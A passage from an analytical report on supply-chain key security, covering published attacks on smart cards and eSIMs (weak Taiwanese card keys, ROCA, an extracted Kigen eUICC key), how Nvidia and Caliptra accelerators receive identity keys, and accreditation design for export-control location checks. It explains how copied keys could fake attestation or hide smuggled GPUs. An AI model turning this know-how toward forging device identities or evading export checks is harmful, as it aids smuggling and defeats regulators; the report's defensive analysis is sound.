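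The GSMA could narrow this gap without naming any site by publishing how many audits end with an NC, which requirements sites fail most often and how many certificates it has withdrawn. Buyers could then see whether the audits find real faults, although the figures wouldn't include thefts that auditors miss.

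## Failures that a site audit does not test for

A site can guard its doors, count every chip and erase every copy of a key, and still ship chips whose keys an outsider can obtain. Some chips generate keys so weak that anyone can work them out. Others have strong keys, but a software flaw lets an attacker read them after the chips leave the factory. SAS-UP leaves such faults to product evaluators, who have missed some of them.

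### Taiwanese citizen cards with predictable keys

Taiwanese citizens use a smart card, the Citizen Digital Certificate, to file taxes and deal with other government services online. An official at a registration office puts the card into a reader, and the card generates an RSA key pair. The government's certificate authority, MOICA, then signs a certificate for the public key. The private key never leaves the card. (Estonia's contract required the same, but its manufacturer generated some keys outside the chip.)

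Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, describe how they downloaded about three million of these certificates in March 2012. Among them were nearly 2.1 million different 1,024-bit public keys. Each contains the product of two secret primes. If two cards happen to use the same prime, anyone can find it by dividing repeatedly and keeping the remainders, as in this toy example:

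3,763 ÷ 3,233 leaves 530; 3,233 ÷ 530 leaves 53; 530 ÷ 53 leaves 0

So 53 divides both numbers, and dividing each by 53 gives the other factors, 71 and 61. The method is still fast for numbers with several hundred digits, which are practically impossible to factor one at a time.

The researchers checked all the keys for shared primes in 45 minutes and broke 103 of them. One prime appeared in 46 keys:

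*p* = 2⁵¹¹ + 2⁵¹⁰ + 761

The random number generator had apparently produced only zeros, and the card's software had then set the first two bits to 1 and taken the next prime. Other primes came from short patterns, such as 001, repeated from end to end. The researchers tried more patterns of this kind, then looked for primes that differed from a pattern in a few places. In total, they broke 184 keys, 81 of which shared no prime with any other key.

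This is about one key in 11,300, so spot checks would have been of little use. If somebody had tested 1,000 cards at random, the chance of including even one of the 184 would have been

1 − (1 − 184 ÷ 2,086,177)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 8%

A card with a weak key also signs correctly, so it would have passed an ordinary test of whether it works.

The chip had built-in tests that should have detected such an obvious failure, but MOICA confirmed that these tests were not switched on in some cards. It estimated that about 10,000 cards had been issued without them switched on.

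BSI had certified the chip at EAL4+ after tests by T-Systems, according to the SmartFacts project's website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*. The card and its operating system had passed FIPS 140-2 at level 2 after tests by another laboratory, DOMUS. BSI's certification left further processing of the random numbers to whoever wrote the card's software, and the FIPS validation applied only when the card ran in "FIPS mode", which switched on the card's own tests. The card also had a mode without those tests, and neither certification prevented MOICA's supplier from delivering cards that used it.

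A better product evaluation could have found the weak generator, and Bernstein and colleagues recommend that certifiers assess the quality of random numbers and prohibit error-prone modes. A site audit could at best have found that the cards were set to the wrong mode. It is unclear who chose the mode, but if the card maker set it during production, an auditor could have checked it against the conditions of the FIPS validation. The GSMA's rules on random numbers would have helped less, because they cover generators that a site uses to make keys, and these cards made their own keys.

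### Infineon's restricted primes

In Taiwan, the random number generator failed on a small share of cards. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, described a different flaw in October 2017, which became known as ROCA. It affected every RSA key made with a software library that Infineon, a large maker of security chips, supplied for use on such chips, even though the random number generator worked.

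Finding large primes is slow work for a small chip. Probably to save time, the library built them to a formula:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

Here *k* and *a* are random numbers, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. *M* is the product of at least the first few dozen primes. It depends only on the length of the key, so an attacker knows it.

Take a much smaller *M*:

2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210

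If you divide ordinary large primes by 210, you can get 48 different remainders. Powers of 65,537 leave only 12 of them: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. Someone looking for a factor between 210 and 420 therefore has 12 numbers to try instead of 48. Suppose that the public key is 66,511. The first candidate, 211, doesn't divide it, but the second does:

66,511 = 227 × 293

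With a real *M*, the restriction is far more severe. For a 512-bit key, the library chose each prime from about 2⁹⁹ numbers instead of 2²⁵⁶.

That is still too many to try one by one, but the attacker doesn't have to guess the whole prime. A technique called Coppersmith's method can calculate the rest of a prime from about half of its bits, and knowing the remainder for a large *M* is as useful as knowing that many bits. The attacker guesses a remainder, runs the method and checks whether the result divides the public key. Nemec and colleagues also found that they could replace *M* with a smaller number that divides it. This left far fewer remainders to guess, but each one still gave enough information about the prime. For a 2,048-bit key, they needed at most about 21 billion guesses:

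21 billion × 0.212 seconds ≈ 141 years

This is the time on one processor core, and an attacker can divide the work among thousands. The researchers estimated that the attack would cost at most about $40,000 on rented computers, and half that on average. Breaking a 1,024-bit key would have cost at most $76. Their method was not practical against keys of 3,072 or 4,096 bits.

The formula can also be detected from the public key. Multiplying two powers of 65,537 gives another power of 65,537, so the product of the two primes also leaves one of the permitted remainders. In the example, 66,511 leaves a remainder of 151. A real key almost never has a permitted remainder by coincidence, and a laptop can check for one in microseconds.

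The library was in products certified to FIPS 140-2 and to Common Criteria EAL5+. The researchers put the number of affected devices at tens of millions or more:

| Product | What the researchers found | What someone could do with a broken key |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian identity cards | More than half of the ordinary cards in a large sample, and all cards for e-residents | Impersonate the holder online |
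| Slovak identity cards | Affected keys in a very small sample | Forge the holder's electronic signature |
| Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), security chips in computers | About 24% of 41 laptop models | Forge attestations, and in some configurations decrypt a stolen laptop's disk |
| YubiKey 4 security tokens | Probably the source of most of the 2,892 affected keys on a server for encrypted email | Read or forge the owner's messages |

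The chip maker permanently embeds in each TPM an endorsement key that identifies the device during production. An attacker who calculated the key's private half could use it to vouch for keys that had never been in a TPM. The attacker needs only the public half for this calculation, so even perfect protection at the factory would not prevent it.

A site auditor would have had almost no chance of finding this flaw in time, because the random numbers were good and the keys didn't repeat. Product evaluators were better placed, but according to Nemec and colleagues, Infineon supplied the library without its source code, even for certification. The researchers found the flaw without any code, by exporting large numbers of keys from cards and noticing that the primes left some remainders too often when divided by small primes. An evaluator could have done the same. Now that the pattern is known,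 any site that generates RSA keys or certificates can check every public key for it with almost no effort.

### A private key extracted from a Kigen eUICC

In March 2025, Security Explorations sent Kigen proof that it had extracted the private key of one of Kigen's eUICCs. eUICCs can run small applications written for Java Card, a version of Java for smart cards. The chip should isolate these applications from each other and from its secrets. On Kigen's chip, a malicious application could bypass this isolation and read the memory.

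The researchers had physical access to the card and knew the keys needed to install applications on it. They could not rule out that someone with those keys could attack a card over the mobile network. In 2019 they had reported similar weaknesses in Java Card to Oracle, which owns the technology, and Oracle had played them down. Kigen said that it had written its own software from scratch and that its team had not known about those findings.

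With the private key and certificate, the researchers could download operators' profiles without the card. Their program worked with servers run by Idemia and Thales, among others, and apparently no server detected that one chip was collecting profiles from operators in several countries. The researchers used only profiles they had bought. They could not have downloaded a profile that somebody else had already downloaded, because the server ties it to that person's chip.

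On 4 July 2025, researchers put copies of one profile into two phones on Orange's Polish network. When they switched on the second phone, it received the subscriber's calls and text messages, and the first stopped receiving them. A thief could use such a copy to intercept login codes.

Kigen paid the researchers $30,000 and agreed with them on 90 days of silence. In July it published *Patches Distributed and All Customers Notified* (2025), which attributes the problem to a standard GSMA test profile whose installation keys were publicly known. Kigen stopped its chips from accepting applications through test profiles, added protection to its Java Card software, and told Security Explorations that it had already updated millions of eSIMs. The GSMA changed the test profile and issued guidance on preventing malicious applications. GSMA's *Annex C eSIM Certification Applicability* (2025) lists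 this guidance for all consumer and IoT eSIM products from 25 June 2025.

Security Explorations objects that the test profile was only one way to install the application, and that the weakness was in Kigen's Java Card software. This seems right, because the chip's barriers should hold against an application even after it has been installed. Later that July the researchers reported another flaw, in how Kigen's chips update their software. More than four weeks later, they said they had received no reply. They sent Thales reports on possible flaws in August. The original attack did not work directly on an eUICC from Giesecke+Devrient, which organizes its memory differently.

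There is no sign that anyone mishandled a key at a Kigen site. In 2024 the GSMA certified a Kigen site until June 2026, provided a supporting site kept its certification (*SAS UP Certificate Kigen India Pvt Ltd. Noida India*, 2024). It is unclear whether the broken card came from that site. Kigen cards sold under different brands shared a secret key in the part of the chip that holds its certificates, which might have interested a site auditor. An auditor could ask a site which secret values are the same in every chip it produces, and why.

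### The product scheme beside SAS

The GSMA has a separate scheme for the chip, eUICC Security Assurance (eSA). It works like a Common Criteria evaluation, with procedures adapted to eUICCs, and GSMA's *eUICC Security Assurance Principles* (2025) sets out the rules:

| | SAS-UP | eSA |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A site and the way its staff handle keys and chips | An eUICC's hardware and software, including Java Card, but not operators' profiles |
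| Who examines it | Two auditors from companies chosen by the GSMA | A licensed laboratory, whose work a certification body such as TrustCB reviews |
| Who pays them | The GSMA, with the site's fee | The manufacturer |
| Attempts to break in | None | Tests against current attack techniques |
| Length of a full certificate | Normally two years | Five years |

The scheme covers Java Card, yet Kigen's chip passed despite its flaw. When Security Explorations asked in June 2025 how that could have happened, GSMA staff wrote that the vulnerabilities "were not within the scope of the initial programme". They said the GSMA was reconsidering the scope, but would not discuss any particular product.

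One explanation is that evaluators test a product against a written list of requirements. GSMA staff confirmed that none of the eSIM specifications required anyone to perform bytecode verification, a check that an application's code obeys the rules of the language before it runs. If evaluators assume that applications are checked before they reach the chip, they have little reason to test one that breaks the rules. The missing requirement left a gap between the chip and the companies that send it applications. Common Criteria evaluators look for this kind of gap when they combine sites.

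The GSMA now recommends bytecode verification. Until all chips are protected, security depends partly on everyone who can install applications, including operators and the companies that run profile servers. A weakness in the product therefore makes the site audits of those companies more important. Security Explorations counted 44 sites accredited under SAS-SM in July 2025.

In March 2026, Kigen announced eSA certification for its consumer and IoT eSIM products (IoT Now, *Kigen GSMA eSA certified eSIMs bring security patching at scale*, 2026). It is unclear whether the broken model had held an eSA certificate, or whether the new evaluations included an attack like the one from 2025. Buyers should ask about both, because GSMA staff and members can agree to waive individual security requirements. They should also ask when the laboratory last tested the product against new attacks. A manufacturer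 has to repeat this testing to renew the certificate, which may happen only once in five years.

The two schemes also do not ensure that customers learn of a flaw once it is known. GSMA staff told Security Explorations in 2024 that a SAS site must notify outside parties of incidents at the production site, but not of vulnerabilities in the product. They added that the GSMA has no role between SIM vendors and their customers, so it would not normally know whether operators had received a patch. A manufacturer could therefore learn that its chips leak keys, tell no one and still meet the SAS requirement on incidents. Kigen did tell its customers, but an operator that wants to be sure of a warning needs to make it a duty in its supply contract.

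### Deciding which keys to revoke

A patch can stop further thefts, but a stolen key remains usable until somebody revokes its certificate or blocks the device. To do that, they have to know which keys are unsafe.

In April 2012, Bernstein and colleagues gave MOICA their list of the 103 keys with shared primes. The authorities revoked the certificates and replaced the cards for those keys only, which left the 81 weak keys that the researchers had not yet found. The researchers argue that even one repeated prime justifies revoking every key from the same generation of hardware. After the researchers sent a longer list in June 2013, the authorities began contacting 408 registration offices to trace and replace all the vulnerable cards from the batch.

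ROCA was easier to trace, because anyone with a list of public keys could pick out the affected ones. Replacing those keys was harder. CRoCS's *ROCA*, the researchers' page on the flaw, lists Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu among the vendors that issued updates. But no update could change a TPM's endorsement key, and Nemec and colleagues thought organizations would have to replace whole laptops.

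An extracted eUICC key is the hardest to deal with, because its certificate looks the same as before. If the theft is known, every profile server operator can block that chip, but the thief can buy another card of the same model and extract its key. Revoking the EUM certificate would block all of these keys, but Security Explorations estimates that Kigen would then have to issue millions of new certificates and load one into each genuine chip.

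The researchers did not know in 2025 whether Kigen had revoked any certificates, and it is unclear whether it has since. The keys may remain valuable for a long time. Security Explorations found one chip certificate valid for 100 years and another, on the Giesecke+Devrient chip, for 7,984 years. It may be more useful for servers to watch for a chip that downloads an implausible number of profiles, or profiles from operators in many countries. This would have exposed the researchers' downloads, but not a thief who took only one profile.

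### Certificates that claim only their own scope

The GSMA can fairly reply that SAS-UP certification was never a guarantee that a chip is secure. Each certificate lists what the auditors examined and carries a disclaimer. The FIPS validation of the Taiwanese card likewise specified the mode it covered. Re-evaluating a chip's software at every site that loads keys into it would also be impractical, so the work has to be divided.

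This defence holds if buyers read the scope, but those who rely on the certificates often describe them more broadly. MOICA told citizens that their cards were "high security" and had FIPS accreditation, without mentioning modes. In December 2025, half a year after GSMA staff explained what the product scheme left out, GSMA's *eSIM Compliance Report* (2025) described the compliance process as verifying "the correct and secure operation of the eSIM products". Kigen published a quotation from its head of standards, Said Gharout, saying that standardized site security provides "the trust and reliability needed to support large-scale deployments". He was talking about sites, but a buyer could easily think he meant the chips.

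The assessments behind an EUM certificate each have their own scope and expiry date, but a profile server cannot read that scope and checks only the chain of signatures before accepting or rejecting the chip. Servers accepted Security Explorations' program because the signatures were valid, and the signatures could not show that the key was no longer inside a chip.

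## How AI accelerators get their identity keys today

AI accelerators are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs, which leave the factory with a device identity key and a certificate, much as eUICCs do. Customers use the key and certificate to check that a rented GPU is genuine before they send it confidential data. The US government wants to know where exported GPUs are, and Nvidia's tool for locating them relies partly on the same kind of key.

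Nvidia and outside researchers have explained fairly well how a GPU proves its identity. Much less is public about how the GPU gets its key, including who generates it, in which building, and whether a copy remains there.

### Nvidia's GPUs

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent analysis, each GPU has a unique device identity key burned into its fuses during silicon manufacturing. Fuses are tiny circuit elements that can be changed only once, so the key can't be replaced later. Only one small processor on the chip, SEC2, can read it. The public half of the key is stored in a separate memory attached to the GPU, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023).

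The GPU doesn't sign its attestation reports with this key directly. When it starts, it mixes the secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. The complete chain has five certificates:

| Certificate | What it identifies | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia | Its own stored copy |
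| Model | Presumably the type of GPU | Nvidia's driver |
| Provisioner | The Nvidia authority that signs the certificates of individual GPUs | Nvidia's driver |
| Device identity | One GPU | The GPU |
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | The GPU |

A verifier, which is usually software run by the customer, works through the chain in this order:

1. It replaces the root certificate that the driver supplies with its own copy, so that a tampered driver can't introduce a false root.
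2. It checks the signatures and asks Nvidia's online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a report from the GPU and checks the signature.
4. It compares the measurements in the report, up to 64 of them, with the values that Nvidia publishes for that firmware and driver.

Someone with a copy of the identity key could probably pass all four checks without owning a GPU. They could generate their own attestation key, sign its certificate with the stolen key, and fill in the report with values from Nvidia's published list. Revocation would stop them only after Nvidia learned of the theft.

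How the key gets into the fuses therefore matters a great deal. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) mentions a key "fused onto the GPU" but doesn't explain who generates it, where, or whether a copy ever exists outside the chip. "Silicon manufacturing" is also a vague description of the production step, since it could mean testing on the wafer or testing after packaging, which may happen at different companies.

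Other design details are missing. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that the method for installing SEC2's firmware is unknown. In the later analysis, the researchers found that an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents give conflicting accounts of which processor performs attestation. An outside auditor would need documents that Nvidia hasn't published.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that, before attestation, a server's operator has simply trusted the hardware vendors to have done "the right thing". Attestation can confirm which firmware the GPU is running, but not how the vendor handled the key. Nvidia's confidential mode is also not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks. That is reasonable if a cloud company guards the servers for its customers, but a regulator may suspect the chips' owner, who can take one to a laboratory and spend months attacking it.

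### What Nvidia has published about its other products

Nvidia has revealed more about the switch tray, the unit that connects the GPUs in a rack. Each tray's private key is in a TPM, a separate security chip. NVIDIA (2026) describes three levels of signing authority above the tray. The first is the root, and the company keeps the second at its headquarters. The third consists of "provisioning facility" authorities, which sign the trays' certificates and install them. Each manufacturing facility has several of these authorities.

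If the keys of these authorities are kept at the factories, each factory can create valid identities, like a SIM site that holds an EUM key. If Nvidia keeps the keys elsewhere and the factories connect remotely, the connection needs protection instead. The description fits either arrangement.

NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four of these third-level certificates, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, for the trays in its Vera Rubin systems, but doesn't name the factories. If someone broke into one factory, an outsider couldn't tell from the list which trays to distrust. NVIDIA may well keep internal records that trace each tray to its factory, as the GSMA requires for eUICCs.

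Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network chip receives its device certificate during manufacturing, in write-protected memory, according to the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The provisioner certificate in the GPUs' certificate chain suggests that they get their certificates in a similar way, but this is a guess.

Nvidia's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning*, which advises customers who build products around Jetson, its small computer for robots and other devices, warns that the factory floor "might not have a high level of security". The customer therefore encrypts the fuse data in an HSM, so the factory handles only encrypted data. The chip decrypts it with a key in its internal memory. But Nvidia calls this key a shared platform key, so someone who extracted it from one chip might be able to read data meant for many others.

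Nvidia's engineers had considered the problem years earlier. *Secure provisioning of semiconductor chips in untrusted manufacturing factories* (Huang, Chou and Woo, 2019), a patent filed in 2017, also describes storing provisioning keys in the chip's permanent start-up memory, though current GPUs may work differently.

### Caliptra, AMD and Google

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its identity and checks its first software. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project, and any chip maker can build the design into a processor. Its fuses hold a seed, called the unique device secret, from which the chip derives its identity key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the process:

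1. A testing machine unlocks the blank chip, tests it and programs the first fuses, including codes that control later access.
2. After more tests, the machine switches the chip to its manufacturing state.
3. It programs the remaining fuses. These include the unique device secret, for which it follows a special sequence with the Caliptra part of the chip.
4. The chip produces a certificate request with a check value that only someone who knows a shared secret can compute.
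5. The machine forwards the request to an HSM, which verifies the check value and signs the certificate.

The private key never has to leave the chip. But the testing machine carries every message between the chip and the HSM, so whoever controls it is in the same position as the insider Handschuh and colleagues described. The check value should stop that person from submitting their own key, unless they know the shared secret. An auditor would also want to know whether the seed's random bits come from a generator inside the chip or from outside it.

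The three best-documented cases compare as follows:

| | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Nvidia switch tray | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the secret is | Fuses on the GPU | A separate TPM | Fuses, as a seed for the key |
| When the maker fixes the identity | "Silicon manufacturing" | Before Nvidia delivers the tray | During chip testing |
| Who signs the certificate | Nvidia's provisioner authority | A provisioning facility authority | An HSM that receives the chip's request |
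| What an auditor would still have to ask | Who generates the key, and in which building | Where the facility authorities' keys are | Who supplies the seed, and who knows the shared secret |

A data-center operator can reduce its dependence on the factory. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-center hardware, has a draft specification with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom. It lets an operator issue its own certificate for a chip on arrival. With Caliptra, the operator can also program random data of its own into the fuses, and the chip derives a second identity key from both:

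factory identity = *f*(factory seed)

operator's identity = *f*(factory seed, operator's random data)

Someone who extracted the seed in the supply chain can calculate the first key but not the second. The operator still has to trust the maker's certificate when it enrols the chip, because an impostor that passes the certificate check also gets a valid operator certificate.

This protects the operator against the supply chain, but it doesn't protect a regulator against the operator. The draft allows a chip to have certificates from several parties at once, so a regulator could in principle enrol chips itself before export. However, several sections of the draft are still placeholders, and it leaves out revocation.

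AMD's and Google's contributions concern other products, so they don't show how AMD's Instinct accelerators or Google's TPUs get their keys. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain how Microsoft's cloud relies on attestation by a security processor in AMD's server CPUs. Google has backed OpenTitan, an open design for a separate security chip. According to OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, that chip gets its first identity and certificate only at manufacture. A regulator would have to put the same questions to each company about each product.

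### From wafer to server

Nvidia designs its GPUs but doesn't run chip factories. The US Department of Energy (2023) named TSMC and Samsung as Nvidia's manufacturing partners. When Nvidia announced plans for American production in April 2025, it named TSMC to make the chips, Amkor and Siliconware to package and test them in Arizona, and Foxconn and Wistron to build complete systems in Texas. A GPU may therefore pass through the premises of three or four companies before it reaches a customer.

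Some of these companies have site certificates, which a hurried buyer could mistake for evidence about accelerators:

| Company | Published certificate | What it says about accelerator keys |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Samsung, Amkor | Common Criteria certificates from BSI for some of their sites, early 2025 | Nothing, unless the Site Security Target for the right site includes them |
| Siliconware | SAS-UP for its site in Taichung, Taiwan, until October 2026 | Nothing, because SAS-UP covers only UICCs |

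Siliconware's accreditation is also limited to a plant in Taiwan and does not cover the one planned for Arizona. Even if the company tested GPUs at the Taiwan plant, the auditors would have checked the systems that handle UICC data, not the machine that programs a GPU's fuses. The plant's guards and fences might protect both products.

The Common Criteria certificates are harder to rule out without reading them, because each site chooses its own scope. A certificate for making smart-card chips doesn't cover accelerators, even if the same company makes them next door. For a certificate to cover an accelerator's keys, its Site Security Target would have to list those keys as assets and include the equipment that generates or loads them.

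The testing site probably matters most. If Nvidia's process resembles Caliptra's, the wafer factory makes identical chips without secrets, and the testing machine gives each one its identity. Server builders handle the chips later and shouldn't need access to a GPU's key, but they may be involved for parts such as the switch tray.

Nvidia's headquarters also belongs on the list, like a supporting site under SAS-UP, because it holds a signing authority for the trays. A regulator looking for the rules on signing keys should start with the certificate policies section of the website for Nvidia's device identity service. Those policies are only the company's promises, so someone independent has to check whether staff keep them.

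### Reviews that don't inspect the factory

The Open Compute Project runs a review programme called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A device maker hires an approved security firm to examine the device's firmware and parts of its design. The firm then publishes a short report tied to a particular firmware version. Such a review could find a flaw like Kigen's, which lets an attacker read keys out of a finished chip. The review doesn't cover the guards, staff or key ceremonies at the site where the chip got its key.

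Nvidia also has a Common Criteria certificate, listed in the public sec-certs database as *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (2026). The Dutch scheme issued it at level EAL4, with the added requirement ALC_FLR.1. That code resembles those on a site certificate, but it refers to the developer's procedures for fixing security flaws. The certificate covers software for vehicles, so it isn't evidence about how data-center GPUs get their keys.

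Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list "FIPS 140-3 Level 2 Cryptography" among the security features of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. FIPS 140-3 succeeds the standard that the GSMA applies to HSMs. It covers cryptographic modules, so it can support claims about the chip's encryption but not about the factory. The Taiwanese citizen cards with weak keys had passed the earlier version of the standard.

### Why regulators would rely on the keys

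A serial number printed on a GPU is easy to copy. A regulator with a register of exported chips could instead check each chip's device identity key by sending the chip a fresh random number to sign. A valid signature would show that the responder had the right key, and the timing of the reply could help to show where the responder was.

Suppose that a server in Singapore sends the random number to a GPU that is supposed to be in Malaysia, and the signed reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and this one had to go there and back:

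distance ≤ 300 km × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km

The device that signed the reply can't be in mainland China, but it could be any device that holds a copy of the accelerator's key. A smuggler who had copied the keys of 1,000 GPUs could ship the GPUs to China and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to sign for all of them. The register would look complete until somebody visited the building.

Researchers proposed such uses before Congress took up the idea. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit suggested that accelerators should save snapshots of the models they train, for inspectors to check later. He also wanted governments to monitor the supply chain so that nobody could amass untracked chips. In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed checking accelerators' locations by timing their signed replies. Supply-chain monitoring could reveal a missing accelerator but not a copied key, so the proposals also need trustworthy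 key loading.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will use the tool to verify chips' identities and locations during US export inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' premises.

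Software on the customer's servers collects data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software supports three generations of GPU but uses cryptographic attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia hasn't disclosed exactly how it will check locations during an inspection. Its earlier tracking software estimated locations partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

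Smugglers don't seem to use stolen identity keys today. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS that describes shell companies, purchases in the name of research and shipments through third countries. Those methods are cheaper than corrupting a chip-testing site. If every exported chip has to respond to regular checks, they will work less well and a copied key will be more valuable to smugglers.

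### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Congress has come close to requiring such checks by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The Senate later added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep all three measures in the final package, which Congress had not yet passed.

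Accounts of what the act requires differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional press release stating that the Commerce Department must introduce location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says that the committee's version did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that it accepted existing security practices. In Eastland's later description, exported chips would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. A company that chose the second option might be able to comply without using identity keys.

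The related measures deal with other parts of the problem:

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | Cleared for the final defence package |
| Match Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by companies in allied countries | Cleared for the final defence package |
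| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their reports | Passed by the Senate in May |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers | In force since 19 November |

*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the whistleblower bill as covering illegal exports. An employee who reported a copied key might therefore have to show a link to a smuggled chip to qualify for a reward.

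These accounts of the bills describe rules on where chips go, who uses them and what companies must report, but no security standard for the sites that load the keys. The enacted text would show whether the Chip Security Act contains one. According to the press release, the act also orders the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft. The department could examine key loading in that study, or when it decides which tracking mechanisms are reliable enough to accept.

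## Designing site accreditation for AI accelerator keys

According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it, would accept three kinds of proof of an exported chip's location: site inspections, sworn company statements, or signals that the chip sends when it connects. Signals are reportedly the cheapest option and the hardest to evade. But they identify a chip only if nobody else has a copy of its device identity key, so a regulator that relies on signals also relies on the site that loaded the key.

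If the regulator accepts signals only from accelerators whose keys came from an accredited site, the scheme would have to prevent two kinds of fraud. Somebody could copy a real accelerator's key so that an ordinary computer can answer for it, or a site could create a false identity by issuing a certificate for a key that was never in an accelerator. A smuggler could use either to fill a gap in the register while the real chip is in another country.

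### What to keep and what to change

The regulator wouldn't have to start from nothing, because the GSMA and Common Criteria have already settled most of the same questions for SIMs and smart cards:

| Choice | Precedent | Change for accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in scope | The GSMA defines the activities; under Common Criteria, the site draws its own boundary | The regulator includes every place that generates, loads or signs identities |
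| Requirements | FS.18 for keys and counting; the European minimum requirements for strong attackers | Combine the two and add rules for fuses and testing machines |
| Auditors | The GSMA chooses and pays two companies; under Common Criteria, the sponsor normally hires the laboratory | The regulator chooses and pays, using a levy on chip makers |
| Frequency | Normally after one year, then every two years | A full audit every year |
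| Warning | The site and the auditors agree the dates | At least one extra visit a year without warning |
| Reporting | Major changes; incidents only if they involve EUM keys or certificates | Also missing chips, unexplained counts and any sign of key copying |
| Failure | Three months to correct the problem | An immediate stop on new certificates if keys may have leaked |

A wafer factory that makes identical chips could stay outside the scheme, as it does under SAS-UP. The scheme would cover the firm that tests the chips and programs their fuses, and the office that controls the signing key. If that office lost its accreditation, every testing firm that depends on it should lose its own, much as with the GSMA's supporting sites.

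Several testing firms may use one chip designer's key-loading software. Under the GSMA's audit rules, auditors can examine such a common solution once, at the company's head office, and then check only that each site has installed it properly. The company must renew this approval every two years. Chip designers could use the same procedure, but a flaw that the auditors missed at head office would affect every site.

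Much of FS.18 could stay, including the rules on doors, staff, HSMs and key ceremonies. The rules on counting and shredding cards would need replacing. A failed accelerator may already have a secret in its fuses, so the site must destroy the part of the chip that contains the fuses. A testing machine that can program fuses needs the same protection as a personalization machine. The regulator should also adopt the Common Criteria requirement to justify in writing why each measure is sufficient, because auditors can then challenge the reasoning.

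A surprise visit achieves little if the guards take hours to check the auditors' identities. The regulator could clear a pool of auditors with each site in advance, and the site could agree to admit any two of them within an hour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a four-level framework for auditing AI companies. The framework reserves short-notice inspections for its highest level, which its creators considered not yet feasible. But that level also includes destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring, and a surprise visit to a factory that has agreed to such visits is much simpler.

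Under the congressional proposal described in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected their chips had reached prohibited users. An accreditation agreement could extend this duty to the sites, which are more likely than the chipmakers to notice a missing chip or a copied key.

Three months is a reasonable time for a site to correct a minor fault, such as a faulty visitor form. If keys may have leaked, however, the regulator should stop accepting new certificates from the site that day and then deal with the accelerators already sold. Revoking all their certificates would punish customers who had done nothing wrong. If each site has its own signing key and replaces it every month, the regulator can limit its suspicion to chips certified in the affected months and send inspectors to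 those first.

A licensing system would allow a gentler response, because a regulator could give the suspect accelerators short-term licences while inspectors check them. Infobae reports that US congressman Bill Foster plans in 2027 to propose a system that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

### Why the SIM schemes are a good starting point

Factories have used the SAS requirements for years. Some accredited sites belong to companies, such as ASE and Siliconware, that also package and test other chips, so these companies have employees who know what a SAS auditor will ask. A regulator that wrote its own requirements would have to rediscover many details, such as the danger of restoring a production database from an old backup.

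SAS-UP also has a procedure for large processors, the two-step personalization of integrated eUICCs. The GSMA says these rules don't currently support other types of product, but this may change. The GSMA could extend them to accelerators, or a regulator could adopt them.

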